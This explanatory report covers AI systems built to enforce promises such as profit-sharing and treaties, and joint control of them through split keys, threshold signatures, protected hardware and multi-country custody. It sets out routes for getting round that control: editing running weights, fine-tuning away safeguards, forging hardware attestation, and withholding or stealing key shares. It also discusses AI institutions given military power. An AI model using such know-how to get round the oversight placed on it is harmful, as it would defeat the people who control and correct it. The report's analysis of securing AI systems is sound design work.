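# Putting an AI Enforcer Under Many Keys: Threshold Cryptography, Shared Boards and International Custody

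## The promise, the AI that enforces it, and the power to go back on it

A commitment problem arises when a party would gain from making a promise now and from breaking it later, and the other side can see this in advance. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why parties fail to reach bargains that would have left everyone better off. The problem is acute for offers to share the wealth from artificial intelligence. A leading company or government may promise the rest of the world a share of its expected earnings, but the rest of the world has reason to doubt that the share will arrive. One proposed remedy is to hand the promise to an AI system that pays out even if the promisor later changes its mind. The worry then becomes who can alter the AI system, which leads to the engineering and law of joint control, such as cryptographic keys split among many holders, boards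 with a veto, and machines in the care of several countries.

In this report, the promisor is the party that made the promise and may later gain by breaking it. The claimants are the people or countries to whom it made the promise. The enforcer is the AI system assigned to carry out the promise.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

In this example, a company that builds AI systems promises a fifth of its profits to the public. The figures are illustrative, and the argument depends only on their order. At the first step, the company wants the public's help, in the form of building permits, electricity, and patience from a legislature that could tax or regulate it. With that help it will later earn $100 billion a year, and without it $60 billion. Helping costs the public $8 billion a year, for example through higher electricity prices. At the second step, the profits have come in and the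 company decides whether to hand over the promised $20 billion. It already has its permits, and breaking the promise would cost it perhaps $5 billion a year in lawsuits and bad press.

| Outcome (billions of dollars a year) | Company | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 60 | 0 |
| Deal, promise kept | 80 | 12 |
| Deal, promise broken | 95 | −8 |

Both sides prefer a kept promise to no deal. But at the second step the company gets $80 billion a year if it keeps paying and $95 billion if it stops, so it stops. The public can foresee this at the first step, so it refuses to help, and the company ends up with $60 billion. Its freedom to break its word costs the company $20 billion a year, which is why it might want to give that freedom up. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites this result and adds that the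 other parties must believe the limit is real.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself so that reneging would be either impossible or costly. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. In the example, "costly" means that a breach must cost the company more than $20 billion a year. If the public puts the chance of payment at p, it expects to gain 20p − 8, so it should accept the deal once p passes 40%. A device that someone could defeat with great effort may therefore still be worth having if it raises p from 10% to 70%.

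But the penalty needed to deter a breach grows with the company's success. If profits reach $500 billion, the public's share is $100 billion a year, and a penalty that was enough at $20 billion no longer is. Ordinary penalties also have other weaknesses. Contracts never cover every case and cost money to enforce, and reputation works only if others can monitor the promisor accurately and the promisor cares enough about the future.

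Advanced AI could also remove the leverage that claimants have now. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as systems that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people, which could automate all human labour. Workers in such an economy could not gain leverage by threatening to strike, and a government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies might hesitate to confront them. Until something like that economy exists, the promise of a company inside a working state is easy to enforce, because the legislature can turn it into a tax. How much the public needs an enforcer depends largely on whether the state stays stronger than the company.

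### Handing the promise to a machine

When one government makes a promise to another, no legislature stands above the promisor. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, consider deals in which a state that leads in AI commits to share later benefits with allies, unaligned states or even rivals, hoping to avoid arms races and gain some stability. They write that states that lag behind might worry that such promises could "easily be walked back" if the gap in AI capability grew steep enough to produce lopsided economic, political or military power. This is the same as the company's second step, except that the promisor may also have the strongest army.

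Their remedy is the treaty-following agent. An AI agent is a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and pursues it over many steps by itself. A treaty-following agent obeys its state but refuses any action that would violate a designated treaty. In the simplest version, the agent writes out its reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes a step. It looks for treaty provisions that the goal or step might breach, considers the plausible readings of each, and estimates whether the risk of a breach is within what the treaty tolerates. If the risk is too high, it refuses. An official who wanted to break the treaty would then have to find another person or system to do it.

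For benefit-sharing, Maas and Olasunkanmi hope the framework could produce "(potentially) nearly irrevocable commitments". The rest of the paper justifies both hedges. The two concede that today's agents are too brittle for the task, and that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match how it reached its answer. They also leave open how one state could verify that another state's agents are treaty-following and will stay so, and how that property would carry over to new generations of models.

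Promises of money pose a further difficulty because somebody has to send the money, while an agent that only refuses forbidden acts can honour a ban on cyberattacks by doing nothing. Maas and Olasunkanmi say that a treaty could require actions as well as forbid them, but the decision procedure they spell out ends in a refusal. An enforcer that pays out a fifth of profits needs a duty to pay and access to the funds. A missed payment is easier to detect than a broken ban, although detecting it does not recover the money. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that states expecting a regular transfer would presumably notice quickly if it failed to come, while a violation inside a government's own network might stay hidden for much longer.

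Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most ambitious claim about how long a machine could keep a promise. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they argue that with artificial general intelligence, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

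They argue that digital error correction can preserve a detailed statement of a goal without loss, and that copies in many places protect it from any local accident. A system's values may still drift as it keeps learning about the world, so the institution can reset its systems often to a well-tested state. For a hard case, it can start a fresh copy of the original system, brief it, and ask for a judgment. Where drift is random, it can put the question to many copies with slightly different backgrounds and take the majority view. Finally, an institution that controls far more loyal AI systems than there are people could defend itself by watching for anyone who tried to overthrow it.

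They connect this to broken promises. Groups that disagree could design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it later. They think this could solve commitment problems, which political scientists count among the reasons rational parties go to war.

Before an AI can enforce a promise, someone must solve the alignment problem, that is, learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a simplified version is probably solvable with enough time. In this version, human-level systems are enough, they need not compete with more careless rivals, and their values need only come close to the designers' own. The researchers also think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to eliminate.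 They argue that such institutions are feasible, but do not claim that anyone will build one.

For the company's promise, the most important assumption is that their institution has, at least for a time, uncontested military and economic dominance. In their main scenario, it gets this because most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. A system that pays out a company's profits each quarter has only a bank account and some computers, probably the company's. Even without dominance, the argument gives some reason to think that the wording of a promise, and a machine's disposition to carry it out, could last a very long time. But neither would protect the promise from someone with access to the power switch.

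### An enforcer binds only those who cannot alter it

Other papers identify the same weakness. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers a commitment device that modifies an agent's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves. The agent might then be disposed to do exactly what its user promised, but the user could still shut it down. *Conditional Recall* describes an older scheme, Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, in which parties commit to source code and read each other's code before they deal. The scheme can fail if a party can modify the code after the inspection.

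*Treaty-Following AI* illustrates this problem most clearly, though in an argument about something else. Maas and Olasunkanmi want states to bear legal responsibility for what their agents do. One ground for this under international law is "effective control", which includes the power to order a halt to operations under way. They argue that states would easily meet this test because they supply the infrastructure on which their agents run and will, or should, keep the ability to pause them immediately. That ability helps make states answer for their agents, but it nearly defeats the purpose of using agents to bind a state to a promise, because the state can switch them off. A state that did so to avoid paying might well breach the treaty, but the claimants would again have only a legal complaint against a stronger party.

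Few claimants should want an enforcer that nobody can change. Nobody can write a contract that foresees every case: the company may merge with another, or move its earnings into a form that the original definition of profit doesn't cover. The enforcer may have a bug and pay the wrong account. Its model will become outdated, and someone will want to replace it. Finnveden and colleagues themselves warn of stable institutions with poorly chosen and inflexible values. So somebody has to be able to make repairs, but anyone who can change the enforcer without restriction can also cut the public's share to zero.

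*AGI and Lock-in* suggests the way out that the rest of this report explores. The paper notes that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, and argues that there is some merit in leaving open a few endorsed routes to change, such as democratic voting. The design problem is then to choose those people and decide how many of them must agree.

### Nine key holders

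The power to renege is the practical ability to break the promise, whether by changing the enforcer, stopping it, replacing it or cutting it off from what it needs. A company with no legal right to touch the enforcer still has this power if the enforcer runs in the company's building and nobody would intervene in time. Custody means holding the keys, machines or legal rights without which nobody can alter or run the enforcer. A cryptographic key is a long secret number used to prove to a computer that an instruction comes from someone with the authority to give it.

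Suppose the company's enforcer pays out the fifth each quarter, which comes to $5 billion every three months if profits are $100 billion a year. Nine key holders guard the enforcer. A key holder is a person or body whose consent counts towards the number required for a change. The company picks three, the claimants pick three, and the other three are neutral institutions. A change requires the consent of any six of the nine.

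A rule of this kind is called a t-of-n threshold, meaning that any t of the n key holders can act together but fewer cannot. Here the threshold is 6-of-9. A quorum is any group large enough to meet the threshold. There are 84 ways to choose six holders from nine, so there are 84 smallest possible quorums, each with the same power as all nine holders together.

A blocking group is one large enough to prevent a quorum. When t of n holders must approve a change, the smallest blocking group has n − t + 1 members, because their refusal leaves only t − 1 others. In a 6-of-9 scheme, that is four. The company's three holders are too few to change the enforcer by themselves, but with the three neutrals they have the six they need, so the claimants' three cannot block a change by themselves.

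Before the keys existed, the company's management could decide by itself to break the promise. Now the company needs at least three people from outside, so the claimants can put a higher value on p than they did. How much higher depends on whether joint custody removes the power to renege or passes it on to the key holders. The power is gone, for practical purposes, if the nine holders' interests differ so much that no six of them would ever consent to a breach. Otherwise, any six holders who find a reason to agree now have the power that the company lost.

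## List every way the enforcer could be changed, stopped or replaced

The 6-of-9 rule covers only changes that someone asks the key holders to approve. A promisor that wants to stop paying will look for a route that needs nobody's approval. Finding those routes comes before making any keys, because the enforcer is only as secure as the easiest way around the keys.

### What a key can guard

A key can keep a file secret by encrypting it so that only someone with the key can read it. Keys can also prove that an order is authorised, because key holders sign the order and a machine that checks signatures rejects any order with too few. Some of the things the enforcer depends on can be protected in one of these two ways, and the rest can't be protected by keys at all.

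The first way to change the enforcer is to train its weights further, which can alter what it does while its written instructions stay the same. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from researchers at RAND, the security firm Irregular and other organisations, makes this point. It cites research in which relatively few training examples removed a model's safeguards and left its abilities intact. A disposition to pay is presumably no harder to train away. The key holders can help prevent this by keeping the stored weights encrypted and having the machine refuse to load a new version without six signatures, though they may not be able to tell what the new version does.

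The instructions and the text of the promise are ordinary files, and the same signature check protects them. They need this protection as much as the weights do, because someone could weaken the promise without touching the model by redefining "profit" to exclude most of the company's earnings.

The data is harder to protect. The enforcer pays a fifth of the profit reported to it. If the company's finance department reports $10 billion instead of $100 billion, the enforcer pays $2 billion instead of $20 billion, even though it is working correctly. A signature can prove that the figure came from the finance department and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that it is true.

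Keys don't protect the machines or their power supply. A key protects payment orders from forgery, because the bank can check that the enforcer signed them, but the bank can still refuse an order or freeze the account. If the enforcer pays in shares, whoever keeps the share register can block payment in the same way. Money on a public blockchain comes closer to being controlled by a key alone, but a company's customers mostly pay through banks.

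Sharing the keys doesn't protect the enforcer from a change in the law. The bank and the company follow its orders because a contract or a statute obliges them to. If a legislature repeals the statute, the enforcer can still sign valid orders, but nobody has to follow them.

Finally, the company can leave all the enforcer's keys in place and its machines running, but direct company revenue to a new account and set up a second system that pays the public 2%.

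### Weights are readable while they run

Encryption protects weights well in storage, but an ordinary machine has to decrypt them into its memory to compute with them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who can then read them: the host's operating system, the software that manages its virtual machines, another customer with enough privileges, or a person with physical access to the machine. So when six of the nine holders unlock the weights, they also unlock them for the host, the party on whose machines and territory the enforcer runs.

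The host could copy the weights, or change some of them and run the altered model. It could also copy the secret key the enforcer uses to sign payment orders, and then send orders in the enforcer's name.

Sometimes one employee acting alone can reach a model's weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists as a goal that fewer people should be able to do this. It suggests routing daily model development through interfaces that engineers can then harden. An enforcer that rarely changes would need far fewer people with access to its weights than a model under development.

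### Protected hardware

Processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a mode meant to keep the machine's owner out. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host's software never holds, and it detects tampering with that memory. At launch it also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation, and the signature traces back to the manufacturer. The key holders can compare this fingerprint with that of the enforcer they approved and send the decryption key only if the two match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a similar arrangement for countries that want to test each other's models. The hardware would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's secrets.

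The protection slows the machines, but an enforcer that makes a handful of decisions each quarter could tolerate even a 40% loss of throughput. Asad and Grunseid ran the same Nvidia B200 machines with the mode on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput by 1–3% in well-configured systems, 30–40% with standard software, and 10–13% in training. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but in *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) of ETH Zurich measured a loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's older H100 chips.

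Asad and Grunseid did not test the more serious question of whether the protection holds against the host. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds a blockchain on this hardware, describes two attacks that researchers disclosed in autumn 2025. An attacker with access to the machine places a device on the connection between the processor and its memory to extract the key that signs attestations. The equipment costs about $1,000, and the newer attack takes about 15 minutes. The researchers then forged a fingerprint with nonsensical contents, and it passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust. Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside the scope of what their products defend against, and no software update can fix the weakness.

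A host could use this to cheat the nine holders. The holders would ask for the fingerprint, find it correct, and send the key to a machine with no protection. *C8s* (2026), a design for running sensitive workloads on such hardware, distrusts the cloud company's software but explicitly trusts the company not to attack the chips physically. That trust can be reasonable for a large commercial data centre, where the Ritual engineer points to armed guards, biometric locks and the number of people who would have to know about an attack. It is less reasonable in the promisor's own data centre, where the guards work for the party that the enforcer is supposed to bind.

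Gekker and colleagues propose stronger hardware, a "secure weight module", which is a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the computing inside, and allows only a few fixed operations from outside. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance that could withstand a leading state, and they expect the complete module to be several years away. Some of the designs would erase their secrets when they detect tampering. That protects the weights from theft, but it would also let anyone who can tamper with the device disable the enforcer.

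RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that engineers can already use proven technology to build facilities that protect models from the most capable states, if operators accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Fixed software would suit an enforcer better than limited connections would, because it has to receive profit figures and send payment orders. Even with restricted physical access, someone would still have to run the building.

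### Computing on shares of the weights

Another approach, secure multi-party computation, needs no trusted chip. Each party holds only a share of the weights and can learn nothing from that share alone. The parties compute on their shares and exchange messages until they have the answer, and no machine ever holds the readable weights.

Running a language model on shared or encrypted data is extremely slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that do this. The largest model run under conventional protection had 13 billion weights, a record unchanged since 2024, while the largest public models have more than a trillion. For a model with 70 billion weights, the paper projects that each token (a fragment of a word) would take between two minutes and several hours, compared with tens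 of milliseconds on an unprotected machine.

For example, suppose the enforcer writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each quarterly payment. The fastest projection, 115 seconds a token, puts this at 32 hours. That excludes about 1.4 terabytes of preparatory key material, which another party would have to distribute and which takes about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. One of the slower methods, at 2.3 hours a token, would take 96 days, which is longer than the quarter. For a model with 13 billion weights, the fastest method would take about 11 hours. A small enforcer that rarely has to decide anything is therefore conceivable, if a small model's judgment is good enough.

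Most of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed assume that participants will follow the protocol but try to learn each other's secrets. A promisor that intends to break its promise may not follow the protocol, and protecting against that requires considerably more overhead. Some systems also rely on helpers not colluding. In a two-party method, either party can end the computation by dropping out.

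### Chips that rivals do not both trust

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's signature. Gekker and colleagues note that the vendor manages the keys by default in today's protected hardware. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for every processor they ship, but acknowledges that this is speculation. If they do, a government with power over both the chip maker and the data centre could defeat the protection by legal order, without anyone opening a machine. A claimant country that regards that government as a rival would have little reason to accept the fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and warn that existing chips may not withstand well-resourced states.

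Each side could instead run its own copy on chips of its own choosing. Suppose the company, the claimants and a neutral institution each host one, and the bank pays when two of the three send the same order. Forging an order would take two colluding hosts, and blocking one would take two that refuse to send it. However, any one of the three could copy the weights. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* states the general pattern that adding operators makes wrong answers easier to catch but secrets harder to keep.

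An enforcer may not need secret weights. If they were public, any claimant could run the model on the same figures and see what it should have paid. But the company could also search in private for wordings and figures that make the model pay less, and a company that built the enforcer from its most valuable model would not agree to publish it. The enforcer's signing keys would have to stay secret either way.

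### Four powers and the smallest group

Control of the enforcer consists of at least four powers, though schemes for joint control often treat them as one. Using the enforcer means giving it information and having it act within its rules. Altering it means changing its weights, its instructions or the text of the promise. Stopping it means halting it or cutting it off from something it needs, and replacing it means putting another system in its place. Protected hardware restricts altering but does nothing to keep the machine switched on.

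The table applies this to the company's promise, assuming that the company hosts the enforcer on ordinary machines, the enforcer pays through one bank, and revenue reaches the company's own account first. The last column shows how many outsiders the company would need help from, given that it picked three of the nine key holders.

| Route | Power | Smallest group able to use it | Outsiders the company needs |
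|---|---|---|---|
| Approve new weights, instructions or promise text | Alter | Six key holders | 3 |
| Edit the weights in the running machine | Alter | The host | 0 |
| Report false profits | Use | The finance department | 0 |
| Switch off the machines | Stop | The host | 0 |
| Withhold the decryption key after a restart | Stop | Four key holders | 1 |
| Refuse the payment orders | Stop | The bank | 1 |
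| Cancel the legal force of the orders | Stop | The legislature | 1 |
| Divert the revenue and run another system | Replace | The company's management | 0 |

Any one of these routes is enough to break the promise, so the real threshold is the smallest number in the third column. That number is one, although the advertised threshold is six. The last column is worse for the claimants, because the company can act alone on four of the eight routes.

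Raising the number of holders officially required, even to eight of nine, would not stop the host from switching off the machines. If the same rule governed restarts, any two holders could keep the enforcer off, so the company's own three could do it alone.

The restart row shows why each of the four powers needs its own threshold. After a power cut, the machine needs the decryption key again. If releasing the key takes six holders, any four can block the restart, so the company, which can cause the power cut itself, has to win over only one neutral. If it took only three, the claimants' three holders could restart the enforcer without anyone else's consent. But the company's three could then decrypt the stored files, which would be acceptable only if those files held no secrets such as the enforcer's payment key.

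Most rows with a one have a remedy that needs no cryptography. Requiring an outside auditor to also sign the profit figure raises that row from one to two. Using three hosts under the two-of-three rule raises the off switch to two. If customers pay directly into an account that the company cannot redirect, the company needs the bank's help to divert the revenue. If two banks each hold half the money, either could still refuse to pay, but the claimants would then lose only half a payment.

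The legislature still counts as one decision-maker, even though hundreds of members may have to vote in public, so the count makes that route look easier than it is compared with a technician at a switch. The count also ignores motive. A bank gains little from refusing payments, while the company would save up to $20 billion a year before the cost of lawsuits and bad press. But a government that both hosts the enforcer and makes the law fills several rows by itself, and the only way to raise its number is to place parts of the enforcer under other governments.

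## Split the keys so that no single party holds them

No single holder may have the key that approves changes to the enforcer, but any six of the nine holders must be able to use it together. *How to Share a Secret*, a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, describes a way to do this for any threshold. A group one member short of the threshold learns nothing about the key. If the key were instead cut into nine pieces, all nine holders would have to take part every time, and eight of them acting together would have to guess only the last piece.

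### Shamir's method in small numbers

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. To let any three people recover a secret, Shamir's method sets a parabola's height at x = 0 to the secret and gives each person a different point on the curve.

Suppose the secret is 13 and there are five holders, any three of whom should be able to recover it. A dealer picks two more numbers at random, such as 5 and 2, and writes f(x) = 13 + 5x + 2x². The arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning the dealer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. Otherwise, a large share would be evidence of a large secret.

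| Holder | f(x) in full | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 + 5 + 2 = 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 + 10 + 8 = 31 | 14 |
| 3 | 13 + 15 + 18 = 46 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 + 20 + 32 = 65 | 14 |
| 5 | 13 + 25 + 50 = 88 | 3 |

To recover the secret, holders 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results: 9 − 42 + 12 = −21, which is 13 modulo 17. Holder i's multiplier is the product of j/(j − i) over every other holder j present. For holder 1 that is 2/1 × 3/2 = 3. The multipliers depend only on who is present, so they need not be secret. Holders 1, 3 and 5 would use the multipliers 4, 3 and 11 and get 81, which is also 13 modulo 17.

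With only their own shares, holders 1 and 2 can work out that the secret is 9 − 42 plus the third share, which modulo 17 is the third share plus 1. The third share could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret. If the secret were 6, for example, the curve 6 + 7x + 7x² would have given these two holders the same 3 and 14. For each possible secret, exactly one curve fits their two shares. The dealer chose the curve's other two numbers at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and a faster computer doesn't help. Real systems work the same way with a prime number about 77 digits long, and a 6-of-9 scheme uses a curve with five random numbers instead of two.

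The method doesn't detect false shares. If holder 2 reports 15 instead of 14, the three holders get 10, with no sign that it is wrong. Practical schemes therefore start by publishing a commitment to each share, a kind of fingerprint that hides the share but lets others check it later.

### When somebody sees the whole secret

The dealer who splits a key into shares knows the whole key. If the company's engineers create the key and deal shares to nine holders, they can keep a copy of the key, and the company can then approve its own changes without the holders.

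Recovering the key creates the same problem. Once three holders compute 13, they all know it, and so does whoever controls the computer they used. Suppose six holders assemble the enforcer's key to approve a harmless repair, and one of them represents the company. The company can then approve changes alone, unless the holders replace the key after every use.

Replacing the key doesn't protect the enforcer's weights once they have been decrypted on an unprotected machine, because its host may have copied them. The holders can encrypt the next version under a new key, but they cannot recall the copy. Joint decryption keeps the key hidden from every holder but still produces readable weights. Consent to open the weights can't be undone, whereas a signature approves only one change, so there is good reason to use separate keys for the two.

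### A key that never exists in one place

The holders don't need a dealer if each deals out shares of its own random number and the real key is the sum of those numbers. In a smaller case with three holders, any two should be enough, so each uses a straight line instead of a parabola.

| Line (modulo 17) | Hidden number | To holder 1 | To holder 2 | To holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1: 4 + 3x | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
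| Holder 2: 9 + 6x | 9 | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Holder 3: 2 + 11x | 2 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Sum | 15 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Each holder adds up its column, and the total is its share. The key is 15, and nobody has seen it. Any two holders could recover it. For example, holders 1 and 2 would compute 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17. If the company controls one holder, it learns nothing about the sum from its own number, because the other two numbers are random. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) adds the condition that everyone must commit to their random choices before anyone reveals anything. Otherwise the last to contribute could choose its number to influence the key.

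Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) disclosed that in several implementations a single malicious participant in joint key generation could secretly raise the threshold. If one of the nine holders raised it from six to ten, no group could ever sign. A company could use this to block every future repair, though not to rewrite the enforcer. The holders can check for this by having exactly six of them sign a test message before they rely on the key.

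Threshold signatures also let the holders sign without assembling the key. To make a Schnorr signature, a common kind of digital signature, the owner of a key k picks a one-time random number r, computes a public value from it, and derives a number c from that value and the message. The signature consists of the public value and r + c × k. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, from which an ordinary computer cannot feasibly work out k.

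This formula contains only addition and multiplication, so each holder can compute part of it. In the 3-of-5 example, the first three holders have shares 3, 14 and 12 and multipliers 3, −3 and 1. They pick one-time numbers 2, 5 and 9, which add up to 16, and c is 2.

- Holder 1 computes 2 + 2 × (3 × 3) = 20, which is 3.
- Holder 2 computes 5 + 2 × (−3 × 14) = −79, which is 6.
- Holder 3 computes 9 + 2 × 12 = 33, which is 16.

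The three results add up to 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Someone who knew the whole key, 13, would have computed 16 + 2 × 13 = 42, which is also 8 modulo 17. The holders have produced the signature without any of them learning the key.

Reusing the one-time numbers would expose the key. For a message with c = 3, the second signature would be 16 + 3 × 13 = 55, which is 4 modulo 17. Anyone could then subtract the first signature, 8, and get −4, which is the key, 13, modulo 17.

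FROST, the best-known scheme of this type, has each holder use two one-time numbers and ties them to the message and the group of signers, which prevents forgeries that exploit simultaneous signing sessions. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for it in 2024 as RFC 9591. The document covers signing but not joint key generation, and its appendix describes only a version with a trusted dealer. A group that wants to avoid a dealer, who would know the whole key, needs a separate protocol to generate it.

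### Whether the signature shows who signed

A threshold signature looks like an ordinary signature from a single signer, so the machine that receives it can't determine which six holders took part. A multisignature consists of six separate signatures that the machine counts, so anyone can see who signed.

Anonymity helps a group that breaks a promise. Suppose six of the nine holders approve a version of the enforcer that pays the public nothing. Outsiders see one valid signature that any of 84 groups of six could have made. Any given holder is absent from 28 of those groups, so each can plausibly deny signing. If the claimants' three holders trust each other, they know by elimination that the company's three and the neutral three signed, but they can't prove it to a court. If one of the claimants' holders secretly signed, neither of the other two can tell who it was.

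Hiding the signers gives holders some protection, but less than it seems to, and it deprives the claimants of their evidence. If the company is bribing or threatening holders, a visible signature shows it whether they complied. But if the signers are hidden, the company can still pay once the change goes through, or ask a holder for its part of the computation as proof.

An accountable threshold signature lets anyone identify the holders who made it, and no group can make one that appears to come from someone else. Six ordinary signatures side by side meet this definition, and cryptographers have designed more compact versions for large groups. In 2022, Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo proposed a compromise in which the public sees an anonymous signature but whoever has a separate tracing key can identify the signers. For the enforcer, the claimants would want to hold that tracing key, since the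 six who broke the promise would have good reason to get rid of it.

With nine key holders, the compactness of threshold signatures matters little, because six ordinary signatures take up 384 bytes, while the enforcer's weights may fill a terabyte. The machine that loads new versions of the enforcer can check six signatures as easily as one. Threshold signatures are useful where the receiving system accepts only one signature under one key, as many blockchains do and a bank might.

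### Changing the shares without changing the key

A thief who steals one share a year would have six of the nine after six years. Refreshing the shares prevents this. The holders jointly deal out a curve whose hidden number is 0, and each adds its new point to its old share. In the 3-of-5 example, adding 4x + 9x² turns the shares 3, 14, 12, 14 and 3 into 16, 7, 3, 4 and 10. The first three holders compute 3 × 16 − 3 × 7 + 3 = 30, which is still 13 modulo 17. A thief with the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and the new share of holder 3 gets 9 − 42 + 3 = −30, which is 4, and learns nothing about the hidden number. The thief must therefore collect enough shares between one refresh and the next.

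Refreshing works only if holders delete their old shares, and nobody can check that they did. Refreshing doesn't change the key itself, so six former holders could still sign with shares they kept from the same period. To shut them out, the current holders have to create a new key and make the enforcer's machine reject the old one.

Multisignatures have no key shares to refresh. As Porechna points out, a leaked signing key stays compromised until its owner registers a new one, and a thief who collects six such keys can sign for the whole group. However, removing a former holder takes a single change to the list of accepted names, after which the old key has no effect.

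### Signatures that survive quantum computers

A Schnorr private key is protected by a mathematical problem that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a computer could compute the company's private key from its public key without any shares, so the threshold would no longer protect anything. Shamir's sharing itself would remain secure, because two shares of a 3-of-5 secret contain no information about it for any computer to extract.

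An enforcer meant to pay out for decades has to plan for this. Porechna cites a US executive order of June 2026 that tells federal agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. NIST, the US standards agency, standardised two such signatures in 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about high-dimensional grids called lattices, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which compute digital fingerprints. Neither standard includes a way to split signing among several holders.

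Threshold versions of post-quantum signatures are harder to build than FROST was. In July 2026 Porechna described lattice-based threshold signing, including threshold ML-DSA, as an active area of research and standardisation that was not yet ready to replace today's schemes in production. Hash-based signatures face a more basic obstacle. Porechna cites a proof by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that no threshold protocol for them can use the hash function as a black box. The key holders would have to jointly compute the hash function on secret data, which Porechna considers prohibitively demanding.

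A multisignature avoids the problem because each holder signs with a quantum-resistant scheme. Six signatures in the smallest version of ML-DSA come to about 15 kilobytes.

### A seal in place of a shared signature

Porechna, of EternaX Labs, proposes keeping separate signatures and adding a shared secret. An operation passes only if at least t members have signed it with ordinary signatures of any kind and at least t members have contributed to a joint value called the seal.

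Before anything needs approval, the members jointly generate pairs of secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, by the dealerless method above, and record a commitment to every share. Each pair is used for only one operation. To approve an operation, the members derive a number x from it, and each member computes k₁ × x + k₂ using its own shares of k₁ and k₂, then signs the result. The verifying program checks the signatures and each contribution against the recorded commitments, combines the contributions with Shamir's multipliers, and marks the pair as used. The program holds no secrets, so an attacker who breaks into it finds nothing they could use to forge an approval.

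Unlike with a plain multisignature, a thief with six signing keys still can't act without six sets of shares. This design also has two advantages over a threshold signature: the record shows who approved, and a member can move to a quantum-resistant signature by registering a new key without changing the rest of the system. During such a move, an approval is only as strong as its weakest signature.

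The scheme suits systems whose owners can write the verifying program, such as an enforcer's update check. To produce an ordinary signature that a bank or blockchain would accept, it needs a single secure device that holds a master key and releases a signature when both checks pass, and everyone must trust that device. Standard key-storage devices protect only the signing key, so a member's shares will often sit on an ordinary server. If the member keeps the signing key there too, a thief who breaks in gets both. Six real holders who agree to stop paying can also meet all of the scheme's requirements.

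### Two thresholds that failed in 2026

In May 2026 thieves defeated a threshold signature scheme without assembling a quorum. THORChain is a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies across blockchains, run by independent operators called validators. It keeps its funds in vaults, and no validator is ever supposed to hold a vault's whole key. On 15 May the thieves took about $10.7 million from one of its five vaults. According to THORChain, they ran a validator that had joined two days earlier by putting up a bond, as any newcomer can.

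That one validator had obtained enough secret material to sign alone, and THORChain reports that the resulting signature was indistinguishable from a proper one. A rule required validators to refuse to sign any payment that would leave a vault short, but nobody asked the other validators to sign this one. A second check, which compares each vault's balance with the books, raised the alarm within minutes and began halting trading. The first report says the response "performed as designed", which is true of the alarm, but it came too late to prevent the loss.

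The scheme's ideas were sound, but its code was faulty. THORChain traces the theft to three weaknesses in a software library it had inherited from the exchange Binance. Binance's maintainers had fixed all three in newer versions by 2024, treating them as separate, minor issues. THORChain's security team had reviewed them and decided that none justified an emergency upgrade, partly because it planned to replace the whole scheme. Audits missed that the weaknesses could be combined, and THORChain says no published work had described the combination.

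Chainflip, another cross-chain exchange, was robbed in November despite having a much higher threshold. The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) reports that up to 150 validators jointly control the vaults, and 100 of them must take part in each transaction. On 21 November an attacker emptied the Ethereum vault and took about 123 bitcoin. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), published two days later, puts the loss at about $12.6 million. It attributes the theft to stolen validator key shares and says the attacker made valid signatures outside the network.

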